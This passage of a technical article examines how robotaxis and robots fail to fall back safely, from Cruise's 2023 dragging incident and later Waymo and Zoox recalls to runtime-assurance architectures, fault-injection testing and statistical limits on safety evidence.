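Analysts disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact, but she had only just landed in the lane at that moment. It concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman argues that the car had earlier warnings. It had tracked her as she stopped in a traffic lane, and the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the planner checked only whether either would cross the Cruise car's own path.

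There is much less dispute about the second movement. Exponent writes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The Cruise car drove on a twentieth of a second after it had stopped, through this sequence:

1. The collision program registered a contact and needed to know which side of the car it was on.
2. It looked up the position of nearby objects just before the impact. The woman was mostly hidden from the lidars, which could detect only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane.
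3. The resulting track placed her beside the car, so the program classified the impact as a side collision.
4. For this side collision the program prescribed a stop in the outermost lane, instead of the emergency stop that a frontal one would have triggered.
5. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong. The program therefore treated the spot as unacceptable and drove on to find another.

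The program had to choose its fallback from the object tracks, but its tracking of the woman had been unreliable for about two seconds before the impact, and it had her position wrong. The stored map then added a second error. If either the tracking or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was. Unlike in Tempe, uncertainty about how to classify her did no harm, because the collision program treated everything that wasn't a large object or a vehicle as a person.

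A check on wheel rotation, which used neither the tracks nor the map, ended the manoeuvre. Her body resisted the car's motion, a front wheel spun, and the left rear wheel's rotation diverged from that of the others. Because of this mismatch, the car entered a degraded state four seconds after moving off and began to stop. It had covered 6 metres in seven seconds, an average of about 3 km/h, so the 12 km/h was a brief peak. According to Quinn Emanuel, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres without the wheel check.

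A tighter limit on wheel mismatch would have stopped the car sooner, but in ordinary driving it would cause false alarms on ice or wet leaves. Designers could apply the tighter limit just for the first minute after a collision, when a false alarm does little harm because the car has already stopped once. One side camera also showed the woman's lower legs throughout, but the program detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

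Remote staff could not have prevented the movement, because the car didn't wait for them. It was already pulling over when they connected, within about five seconds. Quinn Emanuel quotes notes of an interview in which one remote worker recalled being able to "see and hear the bumps". Koopman concludes that if a car has probably struck someone and then lost track of them, it should need at least a remote worker's approval before it moves.

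Cruise said in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered 950 units, that updated software would have kept the car stationary. It estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles, so the expected number of such collisions was 0.05 to 0.5. Driving that far without one would therefore have been weak evidence that the fallback was safe.

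California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, partly because the company had not plainly told the agency about the dragging. Two days later, Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Waymo's cars blocked streets because they asked for human help too often, whereas Cruise's car had acted in 2023 without asking anyone.

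Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and then takes its turn. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also request a confirmation check before it crosses. A human provides the confirmation, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the requests came in a burst and a backlog formed. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

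Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. The company says it introduced the confirmations out of caution in its early days and that they worked in smaller power cuts. It has since begun giving its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark intersections "more decisively". Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that this update was reaching the whole fleet.

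### One car and eight hundred

Waymo gave no figures for the requests or the waits, but a simple calculation shows how such a backlog forms. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and 20 remote workers, and each answer takes 30 seconds. When all the workers are busy, they answer one request every 1.5 seconds, so it takes them 20 minutes to serve every car once. Any part of those 20 minutes that a car doesn't spend driving, it spends waiting:

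wait = (cars × time per answer ÷ workers) − driving time between requests

| Driving time between requests | Wait, including the answer | Cars stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 7 |
| 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 200 |
| 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 600 |

The formula doesn't apply to the top row, where the workers are idle most of the time and a car waits only for a worker to answer. As requests become more frequent, waits stay short until each car requests help about once every 20 minutes, then grow quickly. Stopped cars can also block other cars in the fleet, which then need help too.

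A developer who tested this fallback with ten cars would measure a wait of half a minute in all three rows, because a worker would always be free. That result would be badly wrong for 800 cars. The fallback relies on cars getting into difficulty at different times, but a power cut can affect many at once, just as ice can affect several sensors that were assumed to be independent.

Hiring more people is expensive. The company would need at least 73 workers to prevent a queue in the bottom-row scenario, and most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day.

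Sharing answers across the fleet reduces the number of requests. Once a worker has confirmed that a signal is out, every car can use that answer for a while. If the power cut affects 300 intersections and workers recheck each one every ten minutes, that makes 30 requests a minute, which is within the 40 that 20 workers can handle. Waymo's outage information seems to work similarly. The shared answer covers only the signal, so each car still has to check for cross traffic, and it should disregard the answer if it sees the signal working again. A wrong answer would also reach the whole fleet, like a false entry in a shared map.

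### Water, cones and smoke

Several of the recalls that followed in 2026 concerned cars that kept driving when they should have stopped or stayed out of an area. This can happen because a car fails to detect a hazard, detects it but chooses the wrong response, or chooses the right response but fails to carry it out.

The flooding recall is the clearest case of a wrong decision. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might be unable to cross, slowed down and drove in. A better water detector would not have helped, because the car had already detected the water. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop". Transport Topics reports that Waymo temporarily suspended its service in the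 city.

As an interim remedy, Waymo began that same day to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This restriction makes the wrong decision less frequent but does not correct it, and it depends on forecasting the flood. In a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, the company said that it provides more than half a million trips a week in demanding conditions and was working on more software safeguards.

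The freeway recalls involve both detection failures and decision failures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars didn't recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. The filing attributes this to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the zone, or both.

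Waymo stopped freeway driving, began installing new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they detect they may be in one. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 100 metres to stop from 105 km/h and about 21 metres from 40 km/h.

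The update did not solve the problem. Between 1 October and 6 November, eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the recall, the cars did not correctly recognise closures marked by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. On 6 November, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways. Three days later, three more cars drove into a coned-off work zone, as Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) also reports. None of the 11 entries caused a collision or an injury.

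California's DMV then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* quotes the department as calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also stopped freeway trips in the rest of the country and filed a new recall on 19 November. The recall covers all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report, says the company was still working on the remedy.

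The 11 entries in October and November, after 13 in April and May, show that neither the June update nor the limits of 6 November were enough. The counts don't show whether the update helped, because the distance driven may have changed. Limits on where a car may drive can keep it out of closures that the company knows about, but if a road crew moves its cones or the police close a lane without notice, the car has to recognise the closure itself.

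Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its software in July 2026. *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* (Campbell, 2026) connects the recall with NHTSA's call for better behaviour around emergencies. If the cars might not detect heavy smoke, the fault is a detection failure. It also complicates a fallback, since smoke can hide both the fire engine and the empty kerb where the car might pull over.

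| Event | What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | The program placed the pedestrian beside the car | Detect |
| Power cut, December 2025 | Confirmations came too late | Execute |
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Cars missed the closure signs | Detect |
| Flooding, April 2026 | The car recognised the water and drove in | Decide |
| Bay Area lanes, May 2026 | Wrong priority, unrecognised zone, or both | Decide or detect |
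| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Cars misread the closures and kept driving | Mainly detect |
| Zoox and smoke, July 2026 | Cars might not detect heavy smoke | Probably detect |

The power cut counts as a failure to execute because the plan was reasonable but the remote staff it relied on couldn't carry it out in time. No filing or investigation attributes any of these events to failed brakes or steering.

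### A stop command that disappeared from view

Waymo's other November recall concerns when a stopped car may move again. On 8 May 2026, one of its cars reached an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand, and it stopped when an officer signalled. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the intersection looked clear, the car drove off without permission and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Tiền Phong reports that the software did not fully maintain an officer's command while the officer was out of view. Waymo identified no other collision with this cause and finished updating its cars on 6 November.

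Most of the freshness limits above prevent the controller from keeping data too long, but this car dropped the officer's command too early. Unlike a person's measured position, a command to stop stays in force until someone withdraws it, so losing sight of the officer is not evidence that the officer has withdrawn it.

A car can't obey a stop command forever either, since the officer who gave it may have left. A workable rule is for the car to stay stopped until an officer waves it on. If none does within a set time, say two minutes, the car should ask a remote worker what to do and stay stopped while it waits for an answer.

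School buses raise the same difficulty. American drivers must wait while a bus has its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a Waymo car that slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a bus on 22 September 2025, then drove on before the arm had folded back. The Straits Times reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's update had worked, because most of the violations came after the company said it had installed the update.

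### Who may let the car move again

After a collision, moving the car requires more information than keeping it stopped. The system has to establish that nobody is under the car or close beside it, where its lidars detect objects poorly. It should assume that a person who was in front of the car before the impact is still there until a sensor or a human confirms otherwise. That last position might be several seconds old, but the system has no better evidence.

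How long the car should wait for a human depends on where it is. Suppose that driving over a trapped person and being struck from behind are equally harmful, and that a car stopped in a city lane has a 1 in 10,000 chance per minute of a serious rear-end collision. A two-minute wait then carries a risk of 1 in 5,000. The car should wait if the chance that someone is trapped is higher than that, and after an impact with an unidentified object the chance is almost certainly higher. In a fast freeway lane, the collision risk might be 1 in 100 per minute, or 1 in 50 for the same wait, so the car should move to the shoulder unless it has some evidence that it hit a person.

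A remote worker's answer can also rely on outdated information. Cruise's staff first received, after some delay, a three-second clip of the impact that ended before the car moved off. A worker who approves a movement from such a clip hasn't seen what is under the car now. The approval should therefore last only a few seconds, and the car should cancel it if its sensors detect anything new.

The car also needs a rule for when no remote worker answers, and it must never treat silence as permission to proceed. After a collision, it should stay where it is. At a dark traffic signal, it could wait for, say, 30 seconds and then look for a place to park, or cross as it would at a four-way stop if its sensors have a clear view of the cross traffic. The company can answer calls about collisions before calls about dark signals, and keep a few workers free for collisions. Waymo's June remedy for construction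 zones included more remote assistance, which adds to the same workers' load. They could easily handle seven cars needing help in one night, but a storm that closed lanes across a whole region might strain them.

### The case against stopping

Cruise told NHTSA that pulling over after a collision was meant to reduce both the safety risk and the disruption. A car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or hold up an ambulance, and Koopman notes that San Francisco had already clashed with Cruise over blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews. A sensible human driver would clear the lane after most minor collisions between vehicles. The mistake was to apply that response when the car couldn't establish what it had hit or where.

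The same argument supports Waymo's decision to have its cars request fewer confirmations, though remote workers will then correct fewer of the cars' errors. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often a remote worker's answer changes what the car was about to do. If that happened at 1 in 100 dark signals, confirmations at 7,000 crossings would have prevented about 70 wrong decisions in a day, enough to justify long delays. At 1 in 10,000, they would have prevented fewer than one, and the blocked streets would have been the greater harm. Waymo didn't include this rate in its account of the power cut.

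## Writing the rules down and testing them

Several of the failures above occurred when two rules interacted. On Qantas Flight 72, a hold ended during a false reading, and Cruise's car chose its fallback using the same tracking that had just failed. Designers can find such combinations more easily if they write down all the rules for one input in one place and test them together.

### One input, one table

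The table specifies the warehouse robot's person detector, a program that uses the depth camera to measure the distance to the nearest person ahead. The numbers are illustrative. The robot drives at 1.5 metres per second, takes ten images a second and needs one second and 0.75 metres to stop.

| Rule | Person detector |
|---|---|
| Permitted range | 0.3 to 10 metres |
| Permitted rate | May grow by 0.3 metres per image, unless the person leaves at the side of the view; may shrink by any amount |
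| Freshness limit | 450 ms at full speed with 4.2 metres clear |
| Independent cross-check | Nearest object in the laser scanner's data |
| Threshold | Scanner's object is over 0.4 metres nearer than anything the camera detects |
| Confirmation time | Two rejected images in a row (100 ms), or five in ten seconds |
| Hold time | 200 ms, with age still counted from the last accepted image |
| Leaving the hold | A new image passes every test above |
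| Fallback | Brake to a stop using only the wheel sensors |
| Resuming | All images pass for two seconds and 4.2 metres are clear; after three stops in an hour, a worker checks the camera first |

The rate rule limits only increases in distance. The controller must accept a sudden short distance because someone can step out from behind a rack, but nobody can move three metres away between two images.

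The numbers depend on one another. The camera and the scanner may take their measurements 100 milliseconds apart, and in that time the robot and a person walking towards it get 31 centimetres closer. The threshold allows for this and for 9 centimetres of noise. An error just below the threshold goes unnoticed, so the robot has to keep that much extra distance:

0.75 m to brake + 1.60 m that the person walks meanwhile + 0.40 m of undetected error = 2.75 m

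With 4.2 metres clear, 1.45 metres remain. At a closing speed of 3.1 metres per second, that gap closes in 0.47 seconds, which is rounded down to a freshness limit of 450 milliseconds. Images are normally up to 250 milliseconds old, so the controller can hold for another 200 milliseconds.

If an engineer doubles the threshold to 0.8 metres to reduce false alarms, the freshness limit falls to about 340 milliseconds, and the robot has to stop whenever it misses a single image. The change could therefore increase needless stops.

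Range checks are the easiest rule to write. Liang, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Bounding Functions in Safety-Critical UAV Software*, found 109 of them in Paparazzi, an open-source drone autopilot, on quantities such as thrust, speed and sensor values. But a distance reading frozen at 3.0 metres can still pass a range check, so the robot also needs the rules in the other rows.

### A simple controller in reserve

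The fallback helps only if it starts while the robot can still stop. Engineers often arrange this with the Simplex architecture, which *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces to a 1998 paper. Normally, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify drives the machine. A decision module switches to a simple, verified controller when the complex one is about to make the situation unrecoverable. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) notes that only the simple controller and the decision module have to guarantee safety, so the complex controller can be designed for performance.

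For a robot approaching a stationary pallet, the switching point follows from its stopping distance and its delays:

switching distance = speed × (time to the next check + delay from image to braking) + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

The warehouse robot checks every 0.10 seconds, its brakes engage 0.15 seconds after an image, and it brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared:

1.5 × (0.10 + 0.15) + 1.5² ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 0.375 + 0.75 = 1.125 metres

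If an image shows the pallet closer than this, the simple controller brakes. The time to the next check matters because an image showing the pallet 1.13 metres away doesn't trigger the switch, and the robot travels another 15 centimetres before the next image.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the general form. A state is recoverable if the simple controller can keep the machine safe from there. Designers shrink the set of recoverable states by the most that the state can change between checks, assuming the complex controller gives the worst command it can. The machine switches to the simple controller when it leaves the smaller set. If the complex controller could accelerate the robot at 1 metre per second squared until the brakes engage, the switching distance would grow to 1.43 metres.

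This guarantee applies to the robot's true distance from the pallet, but the decision module has only an estimate. Suppose the two controllers and the decision module all use the same sensor, and shiny wrap makes it overstate the distance by one metre. When the estimate reaches 1.125 metres, the pallet is actually 12.5 centimetres away. The robot travels 22.5 centimetres before its brakes engage, so it hits the pallet at full speed even though every verified part worked as designed.

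Adding a metre to the switching distance would cover this error, but the robot would then brake almost twice as far from every pallet. A better solution is to give the decision module its own sensor, preferably one that works on a different principle. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) want tests to record how independent a safety check is of the planner it checks.

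The simple controller also has to run. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. Its guarantee no longer holds if the operating system crashes and stops the decision module.

### What the aviation standard requires

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269), published by the standards organisation ASTM, turns this idea into requirements for uncrewed aircraft. ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active. The method, called run-time assurance, uses two limits. When the aircraft crosses the inner limit, called the trigger threshold, the safety monitor hands control to a recovery function. Crossing the outer limit counts as a failure of the whole system. For the warehouse robot, the inner limit is the switching distance and the outer limit is contact with the pallet.

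The standard requires designers to quantify every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery, but it only recommends that they set an acceptable false alarm rate and prevent "chattering", in which control switches rapidly back and forth. This is a weakness because a monitor can meet every timing requirement and still produce so many false alarms that operators disable it.

The standard's main protection against false data is an input manager, which processes data before the monitor and the recovery function receive it. It checks format and range, then compares independently measured quantities using known models of how the aircraft behaves. It must also label its outputs with quality information such as accuracy and latency, so the monitor can apply a freshness limit. The recovery function may use only data from the input manager.

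These checks would probably catch the shiny wrap if a second sensor measured the same distance. But the monitor and the recovery function both depend on the input manager, so a false value that passes its checks reaches both. ASTM permits several monitors with different methods and inputs but doesn't require them.

The standard also limits where the machine may operate. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that every operating condition needs both a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the machine safe. If engineers have verified a robot's braking only on dry concrete, the robot has no verified recovery on a wet floor, however good its monitor is. The engineers have to verify braking on wet floors too or keep the robot off them.

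Nagarajan and colleagues add that the monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed. This is practical when the decision only requires comparing two distances. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) cautions that deciding under uncertainty may itself require a complex, perhaps learned, program. Verifying the safeguard could then be at least as hard as verifying the function it guards.

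One of the standard's worked examples is a system that prevents crashes into the ground, in which the pilot is the unverified complex function. The U.S. Air Force uses an automatic system of this kind, Auto GCAS, on F-16 fighters. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), Auto GCAS recovers the aircraft with a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up. The paper also describes an alternative in which the machine keeps the last trajectory it calculated to be safe and can revert to it at any time. This avoids verifying a separate controller, but the trajectory was safe only for the surroundings as estimated at the time of the calculation, so it needs its own freshness limit.

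### Filters for learned robots

Recent research is mostly about finding better switching points. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) sorts the methods by whether the safety calculations happen at design time or during operation. Designers can derive a formula in advance, as above, or approximate the safe region and store it. Both methods run quickly but can make the machine switch too early. The machine can also prove during operation that each action is safe, which permits more actions but takes time. A proof that took 50 milliseconds would add 7.5 centimetres to the warehouse robot's switching distance.

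None of these methods helps if the estimate is false. *ActFovea* (2026) addresses this for vision-language-action models by using the robot's joint positions and recent actions to predict how the camera image should change. If the arm has moved and the image hasn't changed, the image is probably old. In the settings tested, the program could often recover from a limited delay. When frozen images persisted, it stopped trying to recover, put the robot in a hold and kept it there. The joint sensors provide a reference that doesn't depend on the camera, but the test is much less useful while the arm is still, because a frozen image and a live one then look alike.

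### Injecting faults on purpose

Engineers can test such rules with fault injection, deliberately giving a controller false, late or missing data and recording its response. In simulation, they can repeat a fault with small changes in timing, which matters for rules with several timers.

Such a test could be small for the flaw behind Qantas Flight 72. Each run could give the flight computer two equal spikes from one sensor. The test would use 25 spike durations, from 40 milliseconds to one second, and 50 intervals between the starts of the two spikes, from 40 milliseconds to two seconds. Testing every combination would take 25 × 50 = 1,250 runs.

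The false value gets through if the sensor recovers between the spikes and the later spike is present 1.2 seconds after the start of the earlier one. This happens in 215 of the 1,250 runs. Testing in steps of 200 milliseconds would take only 50 runs, and nine of them would still expose the flaw.

The choice of these variables relies on hindsight. Before the accident, engineers had no particular reason to vary the spacing of two spikes rather than their height, the sensor affected, the aircraft's speed or its true angle of attack. Adding every combination of ten heights, three sensors, ten speeds and ten angles would increase the number of runs from 1,250 to 3.75 million.

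A written specification gives engineers a less arbitrary way to choose fault timings. For each timer in it, they can test times just below, equal to and just above the timer's value. The Airbus algorithm had timers of 1.0 and 1.2 seconds, which gives six values. Testing every combination of these values for the fault duration and the spacing between two faults takes 36 runs, seven of which would have exposed the flaw. The six times in the person detector's table give 18 values and 324 runs. Someone still has to think of injecting two faults in a row, which the Airbus engineers apparently did not.

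### Frozen and black images

Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, injected camera faults into two robot policies, π0.5 and GR00T, in simulated household tasks. They either turned one camera's image black or froze it. The table shows π0.5 with a fault in its wrist camera from the start of the task:

| Share of attempts | No fault | Black | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0% |
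| Moved another object by over 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Sustained contact force above 100 newtons | 0% | 0% | 36.0% |
| Exceeded a joint's speed limit | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |

Both faults reduced success rates, but the other rows show that the frozen image was far more dangerous. With GR00T, a frozen wrist image made a joint exceed its speed limit in 82 per cent of attempts, compared with 3.3 per cent for a black one.

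For about a second after the image froze, the movement commands pointed in almost the same direction as they would have without the fault. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds, they bore almost no relation to the normal commands. A frozen-image test that confirmed the fault within half a second would therefore probably take effect before the robot's movements became erratic.

However, when the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object more often with a black image (4 per cent of attempts) than with a frozen one (2 per cent). When π0.5 also had no data on the robot's own position, drops with a black image rose to 28.7 per cent. A fallback for camera failure should therefore keep the gripper closed and keep using the joint sensors.

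Training with black images and replacing the faulty camera's data inside the model each raised task success in some conditions. Both remedies could also increase unintended contact or disturb nearby objects. A team that measured only task success might have missed these harms.

### Checking that the fault arrived

A fault-injection program can itself be faulty. In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) tested a simulated arm in 150 attempts to move a block, half with a language model as planner and half with a fixed script. The planned camera delays were 0.56, 1.02 and 1.5 seconds, but Joy reports that all three came out as 0.5 seconds, because the simulator had stored only half a second of history when the planner requested an image. The old image was wrong by 2.5 centimetres, which the grasp tolerated. The test therefore provides no evidence about delays longer than 0.5 seconds.

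Joy also had to avoid a mistake in the test for a slipping grip. Drawing a random number at every simulation step, 240 times a second, made the block slip on every lift, whatever probability the experimenter had set. The final version draws one number per lift. Anyone who injects faults should record both the fault requested and the fault the controller received.

In tests with delays, slips and unreachable targets, both planners succeeded in the same 33 of 60 attempts. They differed only when the program corrupted the planner's output. The script, which doesn't pass its plan through text, succeeded in all 15 of those attempts, while the language model succeeded in none. A validity check caught the damaged plans and ended each attempt before the robot could carry out a bad command.

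### What a clean record can prove

Simulations miss faults that nobody has modelled, so developers also count hours or miles without an accident. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no failure in *n* trials is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

If each of *n* independent trials has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. So after *n* trials without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 1,000 trials, that limit is about 0.3 per cent. If there is one failure, the limit is about 4.7/*n*.

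Testing for rare failures requires very long driving distances. The lower of Cruise's estimates for its flawed response to collisions was one dangerous crash in 100 million miles. Ruling out that rate would take 300 million miles without such a crash, 60 times the distance its driverless cars had covered. If the company changed the software along the way, the earlier miles would count only to the extent that the change didn't affect the relevant behaviour.

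Robot experiments have the same problem, with fewer trials. Suh and colleagues' physical robot succeeded in all ten trials. For so few trials, 3/*n* is slightly too high, but the exact calculation still allows a failure rate as high as 26 per cent. Joy ran five attempts for each combination of planner, fault and strength. Five successes out of five would allow a failure rate as high as 45 per cent.

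The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. A thousand trips down the same aisle at noon provide little information about low evening sun. If the person detector fails only when sunlight reflects off a wet floor at one angle, and this happens on one trip in 100,000, a test of 1,000 random trips would miss the failure 99 per cent of the time. The calculated limit of 0.3 per cent would still be correct for ordinary use.

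A bound from the 3/*n* rule would be worthless against an attacker who could reproduce the reflection on every trip, because the rule averages over the conditions in the test, while an attacker chooses the worst ones. Liu and colleagues, in their survey of robots with world models, therefore want testers to search for harmful combinations of position, layout, lighting and model uncertainty instead of averaging over a fixed set. Even a long search that finds nothing doesn't give a failure rate, because the next attacker may search better.

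### Results that belong together

A test of a safety rule should report missed faults, false alarms, detection time, the outcome of the fallback, and recovery. Suppose engineers inject 1,000 dangerous faults into the person detector and also run the robot for 200 hours without any:

| Result | Count |
|---|---|
| Faults detected | 980 |
| Detected within the time allowed | 930 |
| Robot also stopped without contact | 915 |
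| Robot also resumed work correctly | 780 |
| False stops in 200 hours | 30 |

The detection rate was 98 per cent, but the fallback prevented harm in only 91.5 per cent of cases, so reporting detection alone would overstate the protection. The 30 false stops are just as important, because a robot could avoid hitting people by never moving. Liu, Guo and colleagues make the same point about defences that stop nearly all attacks by refusing every task. They recommend reporting false stops, delay, interventions and recovery alongside the reduction in successful attacks.

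Detection time should be measured from when the fault starts, not from when the faulty data reaches the detector. *Physical AI* distinguishes latency, the time from an observation until the result is ready, from the observation's age when the robot acts on it. That age also includes any wait before the robot uses the result. A paper that reports only how fast its model runs therefore doesn't show whether the robot reacted in time.

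Harm also needs a numerical definition. Joy counted a collision as violent only above 3,000 newtons, because normal gripping in the simulator already produced up to 2,600. A force of 3,000 newtons is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms, so this threshold could miss a contact that breaks someone's hand. Suh and colleagues' limit of 100 newtons for sustained force is a far better guide to danger to people.

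Both studies measure how faults affect a robot, not how well a monitor detects them, so neither reports missed faults or false alarms. Of the 61 defence studies in Liu, Guo and colleagues' survey, 46 cover the robot's actions or the interfaces for them, but only eight cover the integrity of its estimated state. Liu and colleagues' world-model survey lists recovery time among the things that existing benchmarks don't measure. The evaluation of the lane-marking check against satellite spoofing was more complete than most. It included figures for missed attacks, false alarms, whether attacks were detected before the car left its lane, and where the car stopped.

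Recovery should be tested separately because removing a fault doesn't undo its effects. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) locked one of a robot's joints for a set number of steps, then released it and let the policy continue. The longer the fault had lasted, the less often the robot completed its task, even though the joint worked again. The arm had ended up in positions the policy doesn't normally work from. A rule for resuming should therefore require checking the robot's position as well as whether its sensors have recovered, and the robot may have to return to a familiar position before the policy takes over.
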